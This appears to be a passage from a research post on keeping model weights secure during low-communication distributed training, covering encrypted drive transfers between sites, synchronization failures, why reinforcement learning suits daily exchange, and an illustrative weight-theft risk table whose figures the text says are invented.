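Thiergart and colleagues call for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transfers but do not specify them. One option is to encrypt each drive with a new key and release the key only after the receiving site confirms that the drive arrived with its seals intact. The key is only 32 bytes, so it would easily fit under the cap. It could travel over the wider SL5 network, which may connect several facilities. Two employees could accompany each drive, following the draft's rule that critical operations on protected models need two people's approval.

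Guards can notice a missing drive, but someone who taps a long fiber cable can record its traffic for months without removing anything. A courier could still copy a drive during the trip, but the copy would be useless without the encryption key.

If a drive fails or arrives late, the sites must not apply different updates. If A's drive reaches B but B's never reaches A, B might average both updates while A uses only its own, and the two models would start the next round from different weights. The sites could avoid this by sending short confirmations and waiting until both updates have arrived. Each site would also have to keep a copy of the update it sent until then. If the sites skipped the failed exchange and kept training, they would have trained separately for two days by the next one.

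### Why reinforcement learning may suit daily exchange

Each site could generate its own practice answers and train on them, so nothing would have to cross between the sites during the day. Steps also tend to take longer, because the model has to write many answers before it can learn from them. If a step took five minutes instead of ten seconds, a day would contain 288 steps instead of 8,640.

Each step also changes the weights less. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, while Covenant-72B's highest rate was 0.00012, 40 times as large. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so 8,640 reinforcement learning steps could move a weight only about as far as 216 steps of ordinary training at Covenant-72B's highest rate. Copies that stay this close should be easier to merge, although the distance between them does not fully determine how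 well the merged model works.

The evidence is still limited. Miahi and Belilovsky believe they were the first to show that DiLoCo-style training works for reinforcement learning on language models. They tested four models on mathematics problems, and in their largest setting a 7-billion-parameter model trained for eight steps between exchanges, far fewer than even the 288 in this example.

Shipping drives between sites would not work if one site did the training and the other only generated answers. The version generating answers is usually two to five steps behind the one in training. With daily deliveries and five-minute steps, it would fall up to 288 steps behind, or further if the drives took long to arrive.

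### When the benefits outweigh the added risk

The balance depends mainly on how many sites the developer would use without a low-communication method. The risks in the following calculation are invented. Each capped site has a 0.2% chance per year that someone steals the weights through its own gateway. A full-speed link adds a 1% chance of theft, and a slow link, which is easier to encrypt and check, adds 0.1%. In the last row, one of the eight sites hosts a synchronizer, and each of the other seven has a slow link to it.

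| Arrangement | Chance of theft per year |
|---|---|
| One site | 0.2% |
| Two sites, full-speed link | 1.4% |
| Two sites, slow link | 0.5% |
| Eight sites, slow links | 2.3% |

A developer committed to two sites would cut the risk by almost two thirds by switching to a slow link. A developer who could have trained at one site would more than double the risk by adding a second, even with the slow link. With these numbers, the extra sites would cancel the benefit of slower links once there were five of them, or sooner if the new sites were less secure than the first.

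The result also depends on how much the developer trusts the encryption. If a full-speed link added only a 0.01% risk, slowing it down would barely help, and any new site would make the weights less safe overall. If a state attacker could probably obtain the keys, even a slow link might be too dangerous, and the developer would have to either carry data between sites on drives or train at a single site.

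Low-communication training can also be useful inside one facility. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates hardware failures in a run with 1.2 million chips. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism. If all eight groups were in the same weight enclave, the developer would gain this reliability without sending synchronization traffic through the cap.
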